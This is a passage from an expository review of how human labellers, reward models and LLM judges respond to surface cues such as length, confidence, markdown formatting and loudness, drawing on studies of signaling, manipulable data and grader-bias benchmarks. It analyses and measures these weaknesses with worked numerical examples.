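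The departure is therefore real but small. Using the best scores in place of the observed win rates loses 0.0034 bits per vote, or perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. No single trio of models stood out. The result held with a threshold of 50 or 200 votes per pair. It weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and it disappeared when the analysis included sparsely compared pairs.

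Xing attributes the weakening to a mass of uninformative labels. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for leaving ties out. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, they found that Arena ties had almost no connection with how close the two models' ratings were. Ties were about 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts, where both models presumably succeed. Rating systems also predicted later contests slightly better when they ignored ties. But a tie on an easy prompt is a sensible verdict on two good answers and need not reflect inattention.

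Inattention is only one possible source of the cyclic component. The votes come from many people and cover many prompts, and combining groups with consistent but different tastes can also produce win rates that no single set of scores fits. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 newer Arena votes and found that preferences differ strongly by language. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of 52 models overall but last in Afro-Asiatic languages. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so extreme ranks are unreliable, but rankings within languages separated the models much more sharply than rankings within random groups. Xing acknowledges that pooling could explain the result. Repeating the test within one language and one type of prompt would reduce that possibility.

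This study also scores models, whereas a reward model scores individual answers. A reward model could rate every answer consistently and still produce cyclic win rates between models when averaged over prompts. The Arena result is more a reason to distrust a single leaderboard number than evidence about reward models.

### Can response times fill the gap?

The second case study uses a task in which the true difference is known. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) showed 25 people two tilted lines and asked which was closer to a target angle. Each person made 1,344 choices over four days while a camera tracked their eyes, and earned a dollar for every correct answer in a random sample of trials. The experimenters set the angles in steps of 5 degrees, so the gap between the two lines ran from zero to three steps.

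Xing reanalysed 31,854 of these choices. The slope relating the gap to the log-odds, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. For a gap of one step, the first participant would be right about 61% of the time and the second about 94%. Annotators in a preference dataset usually label different pairs, so differences like this could produce the uneven β of the three-answer example. The slope reflects eyesight and effort as well as attention, and the data don't separate their effects.

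A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which line was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Each extra second spent looking at one line was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference. In a second experiment, Tavares and colleagues steered participants' gaze and found that this biased their choices, though people may also look longer at what they are already inclined to choose.

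Xing concludes that response times can distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that the annotator missed, which labels alone cannot do. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion, because its participants could see both lines in full. Small gaps were hard to judge and large gaps were easy, but no large gap was hidden. An annotator who misses a hidden error may decide quickly because they noticed nothing, or slowly because they searched and didn't find it. Neither response time would stand out from those in this experiment.

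Evidence from real annotation is discouraging so far. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on comparisons that each had four annotations, drawn from a pool of 227 crowdworkers, and tested various signals of preference strength. Response time performed poorly, possibly because the workers also had to fill in ratings and justifications. Agreement among the four annotators worked much better, adding 3.0 points on a standard test and matching ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement can't distinguish a close comparison from one with a hidden flaw either, because annotators who all overlook the same flaw will split evenly or follow the same default. The gain came from measuring the combined log-odds more precisely.

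*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) argues that a model needs response times to learn a new person's preferences from examples, because binary choices are not enough. The proof covers a simplified one-layer network. The failure comes from that network and not from the labels, because under the paper's own assumptions, which include a fixed level of attention, ordinary logistic regression could recover the preferences from enough choices.

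*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked reading more directly by blurring the text of 1,000 answer pairs, so that 300 annotators had to uncover it with the mouse. Annotators often decided before reaching the end, and skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected, compared with 16 in the one they chose. Those who disagreed with each other read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315), but the share of words read did not differ between the two groups. This is consistent with annotators tending to skip the same endings, in which case they could all miss an error in the last paragraph without disagreeing.

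### Collecting labels that say more

Xing advises treating an even split as ambiguous and being most suspicious of it when the comparison involves safety, but common ways of cleaning data do the opposite. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgments after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The "slightly better" labels were especially unstable, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This makes the test cleaner but also removes any pair whose important difference was hard to see.

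Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into label collection by repeating some items in a later session, rewording others and randomising the order of the answers. Repeated items expose labellers who have no stable view, and random order keeps a preference for the first position from systematically favouring either answer. None of these checks catches a labeller who misses the same flaw every time.

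Varying the labellers' attention is more informative. A developer could have a sample of pairs labelled at normal speed, then again with more time or with the differences between the answers highlighted. If the default stays the same, the log-odds change by the increase in β times the true difference. A near-tie stays near 50%, while a pair with a difference that labellers had mostly missed might move from 52% to 80%. But careful readers could also rely less on length, which would change the default, so a shift is strong evidence only where such cues favour neither answer. As a cheaper step, de Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of each answer.

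Developers can also estimate each user's attention if they record who produced each label. Cai and Li propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A few tens of expert labels establish how often a careful reader prefers the stronger model's answer, and a user who picks it only about half the time over many comparisons is probably not reading. The method assumes that users ask similar questions and would agree on average if they read carefully, so it could mistake someone who prefers the weaker model's style for someone who clicks at random. It also assigns each user a single level of attention, so it cannot detect a flaw that attentive users miss too.

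## What happens to a cue once anyone can produce it cheaply?

In the examples so far, a cue's reliability did not depend on the grader. The longer answer was better in 67% of pairs, however much weight the grader gave to length. But writers want good grades, and if graders reward length or polish, writers can add more of it. A cue stays reliable only if something stops people who write poor answers from copying it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how difficulty can do this, with education as the main example. Employers can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be. If studying is harder for less productive people, a degree can identify the productive ones even if it taught them nothing useful.

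### A thorough-looking answer as a signal

Suppose half of all authors are good, and a grader gives 2 points to an answer it judges good and none to one it judges poor. Making an answer look thorough takes effort equivalent to 1 point for a good author, who already knows the material, and 3 points for a poor author. A good author therefore gains 1 point overall, while a poor author would lose 1. As a result, only good authors write thorough-looking answers, and a grader that goes by appearance alone is always right.

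A language model then cuts the effort of looking thorough to 0.1 for both kinds of author. With a reward of 2, either kind now gains 1.9 by looking thorough, so everyone does it. Half of the answers are still good, but the grader can no longer use a thorough look to tell which ones. If it adjusts for this, it will give each answer only the average value of 1. Authors still have a reason to look thorough, because the grader may treat a plain answer as a poor one and give it nothing.

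Cheaper signals also have the benefit of reducing what authors spend on appearances. In this example, the average falls from 0.5 per author to 0.1. The economist David Autor points out in lecture notes on Spence's paper that a signal may cost more to convey than its information is worth.

A signal can also keep working after it becomes easier to produce. It separates good authors from poor ones as long as the reward is greater than the effort it takes a good author and less than the effort it takes a poor one. If the language model had cut the good author's effort to 0.1 but the poor author's only to 0.5, a reward of 2 would attract both, but a reward of 0.3 would attract only the good ones. If both need the same effort, no reward can separate them.

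### Job applications on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied a cue before and after it became easy to produce. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The study covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The cue was how closely a proposal was tailored to the job. A language model scored this from 0 to 18 using nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring.

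Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $25.67 price cut, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value higher scores, which predicted that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers wrote more tailored proposals when they spent longer on them, but the effort that kept the signal informative was small. On average, they spent only 1.47 minutes reading the post and writing the proposal.

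For jobs posted after late March 2024, a score one standard deviation higher was worth $14.85, and the score no longer predicted five-star completion. The later sample has fewer completed jobs, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a relationship as strong as the earlier one.

This happened because tailoring had stopped being a sign of effort, not because all proposals came to look alike. Employers could still see which proposals were tailored, and the scores became more spread out, presumably because only some workers used AI. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.88, compared with 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, the ones workers spent more time on scored lower.

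These results come from real hiring decisions, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. For example, applications per job also roughly doubled, from 29 to 63. Still, the timing points to AI, because tailoring's influence on hiring began to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further after the platform introduced its writing tool in April 2023.

Galdin and Silbert's figures on who loses out come from a simulation. They fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the written signal and left everything else unchanged. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they were a poor substitute for the proposal. More able workers also tended to need higher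 pay, so they struggled to compete on price. Employers were about as well off as before, because average wages fell by 5%. The simulation assumes that proposals become worthless as signals. Employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight, so the simulation describes a more extreme case than what had happened on the platform by then.

### When AI help makes a signal more informative

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI help can either weaken or strengthen a signal. In the paper's model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the author's expertise, effort, random noise and, if AI is available, a boost that differs between authors. The reader knows that AI is available but not how much it helped a particular author.

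If AI boosted everyone's pitch by the same amount, it would do no harm, because the reader could subtract the boost. The thorough look in the earlier example is different, because an answer either has it or doesn't. If the boost varies but is unrelated to expertise, it adds noise. If experts gain much more from AI than non-experts, the gap between the two groups' pitches widens and the reader can tell them apart more easily.

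The squared correlation between pitch quality and expertise measures how informative the pitch is. All authors choose the same effort in equilibrium, so effort drops out, and the squared correlation is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(V_e + C)^2}{V_e\,(V_e + V_b + 2C + V_n)}$$

Here $V_e$, $V_b$ and $V_n$ are the variances of expertise, the AI boost and the noise, and $C$ is the covariance between expertise and the boost. As in the paper's illustration, let $V_e$ and $V_n$ be 1 and $V_b$ be 2. Without AI, $V_b$ and $C$ are zero and $\rho^2$ is 0.5. An AI boost unrelated to expertise halves this to 0.25. Helping experts slightly more than others isn't enough to make the pitch more informative than it was without AI. That requires $C$ to exceed about 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between expertise and the boost.

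To test the model, Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 with 343 authors and 801 evaluators. The authors wrote job applications or start-up pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each pitch without ChatGPT and could then use ChatGPT to improve it. Evaluators with experience of hiring or investing in the field each read eight pitches. They knew which ones had involved ChatGPT, and they estimated the probability that the author had relevant experience.

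Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. The lower figure measures how uncertain the evaluators were, and the higher one comes from the logarithm of their squared error. The average squared error was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evaluators were inaccurate even without ChatGPT. Half of the writers were experts, and an evaluator who always gave a 50% chance of expertise would have had a lower squared error, 0.25. The evaluators' estimates did contain some information, since they gave experts higher probabilities on average.

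The effect depended on whether the writer came from an English-speaking country. Among writers who did, ChatGPT helped non-experts more, and the error on the logarithmic measure rose by about 17%. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and the error fell by a similar amount. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people writing in a second language need to know the field's vocabulary to use ChatGPT well. The reversal fits the theory, but it was not statistically significant when they measured accuracy by the evaluators' uncertainty.

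### From human graders to AI graders

The employers, investors and evaluators in these studies were all people, so we can't use the effect sizes to estimate how much accuracy an AI grader would lose. The argument about authors still applies, because it doesn't depend on who reads the answer. A language model can write a long, well-formatted and confident answer about as easily when it is wrong as when it is right. Length, formatting and confidence are therefore weak evidence of whether an answer is correct, unless the model produces more of them when it is right.

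Human graders also adjusted in ways that many AI graders can't. Employers on Freelancer.com gave tailoring less weight within months. The evaluators in the experiments gave ChatGPT-assisted pitches higher marks for quality, but their average estimate of the chance that the author was an expert was 45% with or without ChatGPT. A reward model keeps the weight it learned for a cue until someone retrains it. An LLM judge could in principle discount a cue if told that it had become easy to produce, but each judge would need to be tested to see whether it does.

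The language model that scored the Freelancer.com proposals used the same nine questions throughout and gave high scores to AI-written proposals. Its task was to measure tailoring, so this was not a mistake. But a developer who used its scores to choose workers would have kept rewarding tailoring after it stopped predicting good work.

### How much weight should a manipulable cue get?

Developers could retrain the grader on newer answers, in which the cue is less reliable, so that it gives the cue less weight. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that retraining generally doesn't reduce the weight enough.

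In their model, applied here to grading, the grader sees only a cue $x$, such as length, and gives the grade $wx$ plus a constant. It wants the grade to be as close as possible to the true quality $q$. Authors pad their answers in proportion to the weight $w$:

$$x = q + m\,w\,g$$

Here $g$ is how readily a particular author pads, and $m$ is how easy the cue is to manipulate in general. For a simple case, let $m$ be 1, and let $q$ and $g$ be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant is then zero, and the error in the grade is $w(q + wg) - q$, or $w^2 g - (1-w)q$. The average squared error is therefore

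$$(1-w)^2 + w^4$$

If a developer fits the grader to answers written before anyone had a reason to pad, $x$ equals $q$ and the developer chooses a weight of 1. Authors then start to pad, and the average squared error rises to 1, the same as if the grader had ignored the cue. If the developer refits the grader to the padded answers, the best-fitting weight is $1/(1+w^2)$, where $w$ is the weight the authors were responding to. Repeated refitting settles at 0.68, where the best-fitting weight equals $w$. The average squared error, however, is lowest at a weight of 0.59.

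| Weight on the cue | Error due to padding | Error due to not using the cue optimally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the cue) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (fit before padding) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.68 (refit repeatedly) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (commit in advance) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the answers the grader receives, so lowering it slightly, to 0.59, does almost no direct harm. The lower weight also gives authors less reason to pad, which makes the cue noticeably more informative. The developer has to commit to 0.59, because once authors have responded to it, 0.74 will look better on the data, but raising the weight would bring the padding back.

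If nobody retrains a reward model, its weights stay fixed, but they are usually the ones that fitted the original data. To benefit from committing to fixed weights, the developer would have to deliberately lower the weight on the cue and not raise it when new data seem to justify doing so. The best weight in this example is still well above zero.

How much information the grader can preserve depends on how easily authors can manipulate the cue. If $m$ is 10 instead of 1, the best weight falls to 0.16 and the error rises to 0.77, not much better than ignoring the cue. As manipulation becomes easier still, the best weight approaches zero. Underweighting may therefore preserve very little information from confident phrasing, which a language model can produce with almost no effort. Frankel and Kartik suggest relying relatively more on features that are hard to manipulate. For instance, if the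 length of a borrower's credit history is harder to manipulate than the share of their current credit they are using, a credit score could give more weight to the former and less to the latter.

The result also assumes that authors differ in how much they pad, which is why padding destroys information in this model. If they all padded equally, the grader could subtract the padding, at least until answers reached a maximum length. The conclusion can reverse if the grader also values the skill used to manipulate the cue, as a judge of persuasive writing might. Commitment also works only if the grader can influence authors. If they write for many graders at once, one grader's restraint will hardly change how much they pad, and that grader will use the cue less well than the others.

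### Evidence that is expensive to fake

Evaluators in the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues said they would pay more for other evidence, such as a background check or market research, when the author had used ChatGPT. The average rose from $37.27 to $39.37 per pitch, although nobody had to pay. AI graders can ask for other evidence too. By Spence's reasoning, the most useful kind is easy to provide if a claim is true and hard to provide if it is false. Such evidence can remain informative even when every author has a language model, because the difficulty of providing it depends on whether the claim is true rather than on how well the author writes. It can also reduce the grader's work, since checking evidence is often much easier than finding it.

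A proof that a computer can check comes closest to this ideal. If the checking program is sound, no amount of effort will produce a proof of a false statement that passes, and the check requires no judgment. But the program verifies only the formal statement it receives. An author can prove something slightly weaker than the original claim, so the grader still has to compare the two. Proving a true statement can also take a lot of work, so a missing proof is weak evidence against a claim. Most claims outside mathematics and some parts of computing can't be stated formally enough to prove.

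Graders can check some of what language models produce, especially code, by running tests. Working code passes a fair test without extra work from its author, while broken code has to be repaired or written specifically to pass. Tests cover only the cases they try, so a bug that affects 1% of inputs will escape 100 randomly chosen tests about 37% of the time. It may escape every test if the author chooses them, so the grader should choose at least some and keep them hidden. Running unfamiliar code also requires computation and a secure environment.

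For factual claims, a grader can ask for an exact source, such as a quotation with its page number. An author who has read the source can supply this easily, but a language model can invent a convincing reference just as easily. Asking for a source therefore makes faking harder only if someone looks it up. Cowgill and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT on a court brief. The judge discovered that the brief contained fake quotations and sanctioned the lawyer.

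Using the earlier numbers, suppose inventing a reference subtracts 0.1 from the author's payoff, and the reference adds 2 if the grader doesn't check it. If a detected fake adds nothing, the grader has to check more than 95% of references to make inventing them unprofitable. If the author also loses 8 when caught, checking just over 19% is enough. Confirming that a quotation exists doesn't settle whether it supports the claim, because even a genuine quotation may come from an unreliable source or mean something different in context.

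Requiring evidence can also distort what authors work on. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that employers may shift their attention to a less important skill because AI has left it easier to measure. A grader that rewards citations and passing tests could similarly favour answers that make only easily checked claims, even when the question calls for a judgment that no test or source can settle.

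## Which surface cues do current AI graders reward?

Because overall accuracy can hide a grader's reliance on a cue, researchers usually test one cue at a time. They change an answer's length, tone or formatting without changing its content, and see whether the verdict changes. In some tests both answers have equally good content, so any consistent preference must come from the cue. In others the worse answer has the cue, which shows whether the cue can outweigh a difference in quality. A grader can strongly prefer answers with a cue when the content is equal and still reject a bad answer that has it.

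### Length in reward models

Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that the early reward models used in RLHF often scored longer answers higher, whether or not those answers were more helpful (cited in Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*).

Fein and colleagues tested whether this was still true of five reward models. One, from 2023, uses an older type of network called DeBERTa. The four newer ones include three from the company Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI. For each school arithmetic problem in a set, a small language model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words), then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. The reward models scored each correct version against the wrong one. A grader that ignores padding should pick the two correct versions over the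 wrong one equally often.

| Reward model | Picks short correct over wrong | Picks long correct over wrong | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, so its 84% score came from length, not from understanding the arithmetic. The newer models have the opposite bias. The AllenAI model preferred the wrong answer to the short correct one 19% of the time, but to the long correct one 44% of the time. Clumsy writing in the longer solutions may explain some of this gap, but it shouldn't make a model prefer a wrong answer.

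The newer models don't penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a test set covering many kinds of request, their rewards still rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 (0.61 for DeBERTa). The two results are compatible because longer answers in ordinary data often contain more useful material, while the padded arithmetic solutions did not. A correlation between length and reward therefore can't show how a grader treats padding.

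Correcting for length after training can also go too far, turning a reward model's bias toward long answers into a bias against them. RM-Bench, the test set with the Schrödinger's cat example, has an easy split, in which the longer and more heavily formatted answer is right, and a hard split, in which it is wrong. Shinoda and colleagues report that one reward model, FsfairX, was right on 88% of the easy pairs and 50% of the hard ones. They then applied an existing correction, which estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. Accuracy fell to 60% on the easy pairs and rose to 80% on the hard ones, while overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

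### Length in LLM judges

The evidence on LLM judges seems contradictory. Soumik (2026) compared five of them in *Judging the Judges*, which has the same title as the earlier training study. The paper appeared in April 2026, but its tests ran between April and June 2025. Each of the 50 test pairs had a short answer, averaging 64 words, and a long one, averaging 178, that elaborated without adding facts. Judges could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

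Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found almost no length bias. They used 2,391 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, and measured the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice. It was below 0.011 for every judge. The 21 included all five of the models that Soumik had tested:

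| Judge | Net preference for the longer answer, equal content | Correlation of length with verdict, ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 |

The same models appear in both columns, so better models can't explain the difference. The settings did differ, because Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, and the tests also measure different things. Ordinary answers differ in accuracy, completeness and relevance, and those differences can decide the verdict before length matters. Soumik's pairs remove most of these differences. When two answers are equal in quality, the quality term in the log-odds formula from rational inattention is zero, and only the constant preference for one answer remains.

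A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a judge is neutral about length either, because a careful judge should choose longer answers more often if they tend to be better. A judge that picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs would have a correlation of 0.2 between its verdict and which answer was longer, and one that picked it in 50.5% would have a correlation of 0.011. Human labellers favour longer answers more clearly than that, so the audit's values are surprisingly low for judges that mostly agreed with the human verdicts. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their one grading prompt and one measure of length.

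Soumik's scores have a different weakness, a sample of only 50 verdicts per judge. Claude's −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more verdicts than the longer one, and GPT-4o's −0.04 means it won two more. Either difference could be chance. Llama's +0.44 means the longer answer won 22 more, which is much harder to attribute to chance. When the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26. On 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, Claude always chose the complete answer and GPT-4o did so 96% of the time, so neither judge simply disliked length.

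A grader does little harm by preferring the longer of two answers with the same facts, and some readers would share that preference. It does more harm if it chooses a wrong answer because it is longer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three newer judges on 500 arithmetic problems designed to expose a preference for longer answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 94% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 95%, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B only 76%. We can't tell how many of the errors length caused without results for the same problems with the length cue removed. But Gemma's accuracy rose to 92% after it reviewed its own verdicts for length bias, so it could have avoided many of its errors.

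### Confidence

To study confidence, Fein and colleagues added a hedge to some answers ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...") and left others as flat statements. If $r$ is the reward, they argue that a grader able to tell right from wrong should rank the four cases like this:

$$r(\text{correct, flat}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, flat})$$

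Hedging makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but it improves a wrong answer by warning the reader. Most importantly, a grader should score a correct answer higher than a wrong one, however each is phrased.

All five reward models generally reversed the bottom of this ranking, preferring unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and test set was the AllenAI model on a set of factual questions. On arithmetic, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer less than 1% of the time.

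The preference for confidence also led graders to choose wrong answers over correct ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Skywork-Llama-8B picked a hedged correct answer over an unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of the arithmetic comparisons, much worse than chance. The researchers added the same hedge to right and wrong answers, so tone was not evidence of correctness.

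LLM judges did much better than reward models in a similar test. Yin and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and rewrote the wrong answers with phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the correct ones with phrases such as "It is possible that". Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99% of the time, Gemma 93% and gpt-oss-120b 92%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the judges could reason before answering. TruthfulQA also dates from 2022, so its questions may have been in the judges' training data.

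The same judges made far more errors when the wrong answers instead contained fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon. Accuracy was 79% for Claude, 71% for gpt-oss-120b and 51% for Gemma. Adding a warning about authority bias to the prompt raised these figures to 91%, 83% and 75%. The judges could not look up the citations.

### Subtracting a cue from a reward model

A reward model first turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and then computes the reward from it. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to a cue. For hedging, they ran a model on hedged and flat versions of the same answers, averaged the hidden states of each group, and took the difference between the averages. Scaling that difference to length 1 gives the direction $p$. They then replaced each hidden state $h$ with

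$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The product $p \cdot h$ measures how far the hidden state extends in the direction of the cue. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes that part completely, and a smaller $\alpha$ removes some of it. The correction requires no retraining.

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the first for hedging and the second for correctness, and the reward is correctness minus hedging. A hedged correct answer at (2, 3) gets a reward of 1, and an unhedged wrong answer at (0, 2) gets 2, so the wrong answer scores higher. Removing the hedging direction changes the first state to (0, 3) and leaves the second as it was. The rewards are now 3 and 2, so the correct answer scores higher. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and the direction for a cue may overlap with the direction for something useful.

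The correction reduced the accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer from an average of 22.6 points to less than 2 for every model, and turned the loss into a small gain for DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. It did not make the models score hedged answers higher across the board. If a model had ranked the correct answer first when neither answer was hedged, it still scored that answer higher without the hedge. If it had ranked the wrong answer first, it usually scored the correct answer higher with the hedge, with two exceptions in arithmetic.

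Correcting for length had more mixed results. When the correct answer was long, the AllenAI model's accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, but Skywork-Llama-8B's rose only from 68% to 70%. DeBERTa's fell from 84% to 47%, roughly chance, because it had no way to solve these problems other than by length. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point after the length correction and did not change after the hedging correction.

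Removing a cue completely can also discard information. In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether the model had the answer right. For the AllenAI model, this correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when they removed half of the confidence component, but fell to 0.10 when they removed all of it.

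The method failed to correct reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the AllenAI model, one of the newer ones, did so in 58%. Subtracting a direction for agreement removed much of the benefit of correct suggestions. On one set of varied reasoning questions, it reduced how often the AllenAI model favoured the wrong answer after a wrong suggestion only from 55% to 52%, but the share of the model's mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed fell from 78% to 20%. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend weakly on how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. They don't expect subtracting a single direction to fix that either, because style and content are too hard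 to separate.

### Formatting

Even a large reward model did little better than chance on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Shinoda and colleagues tested INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that led an earlier version of RewardBench in December 2025. It was right on 93% of the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones. Two much smaller models scored 87% to 88% on the easy pairs and 46% to 50% on the hard ones.

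Those pairs differ in length as well as formatting. To isolate formatting, Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) created 500 pairs with the same words, one version in markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text) and the other in plain text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into many separate features, to find ten features that responded consistently to markdown. Setting those ten to zero raised accuracy on the hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, so formatting caused some of the errors. Most of the markdown features were in the reward models' first few layers, which suggests that the models detect markdown early and separately from meaning.

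LLM judges can favour markdown too. Soumik gave the five judges 50 pairs of texts with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The net preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. This was the largest bias Soumik measured in every judge except Llama, which had a slightly stronger preference for length.

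Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to use, so some preference for them may be reasonable. The judges preferred markdown most strongly for mathematics, coding and factual questions, and least for creative writing. But two people who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges other than GPT-4o. The human figure is a rough benchmark, because one of the two readers was Soumik and they agreed on only about half of the pairs.

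A preference this strong could override a real difference in quality. If we ignore ties, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score means that it chose markdown 88% of the time (log-odds of about 2). To have an even chance, a plain answer would need to be good enough to win 88% of comparisons on quality alone. This assumes that the preference stays the same when quality differs, but Yin and colleagues' tests of newer judges suggest that a clear error can overcome it. In 500 arithmetic pairs, the wrong solution had equations, headings and labelled steps, while the correct one was plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 98% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95% and Gemma 91%. Formatting therefore probably matters most in close comparisons with no obvious mistake.

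### Loudness and duration in speech

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six AI judges of speech quality, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five of the six could compare two clips directly. When the clips were identical except that one was 6 decibels louder (roughly double the amplitude), all five favoured the louder one. On average, they chose it 57.8% of the time, counting ties as half. Human listeners favoured it slightly more, at 61.2%, although they heard only 12 such pairs. A developer who used these judges to choose between speech systems could still end up rewarding volume.

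Huo and colleagues compared short sentences with richer ones that had the same meaning, and the judges preferred the richer version 71% of the time. Duration alone did not explain this. When the short clip was padded with silence to match the length of the richer one, the judges preferred it to the original only 41% of the time, and repeating the short sentence didn't help either (46%). Listeners chose the richer version 54.7% of the time, which was not clearly different from an even split, so the judges gave fuller wording more weight than people did. Some text judges similarly favour elaboration that adds no facts. Judges that assess images along with text may share this tendency. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), they were more sensitive to a wordier restatement of an answer than to the order of the answers.

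Some of these preferences appeared only in direct comparisons. One judge gave the quieter and louder clips identical scores when it rated them separately, but preferred the louder clip when it compared them. A developer who tests only individual scores could miss a bias that affects rankings.

### Which biases have shrunk, reversed or persisted?

Length bias has shrunk in LLM judges. The clearest evidence comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which gave old and new judges the same test in October 2026. The researchers padded the less clear of two correct answers to each question. They then counted how many verdicts changed, beyond the number that change when a judge sees the same prompt twice. Padding changed 16 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2 for GPT-4o, and between 0 and 3 for five newer judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet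 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The prompt told every judge to ignore length, so some of the improvement may come from newer judges following that instruction better. A developer who leaves it out could see more bias.

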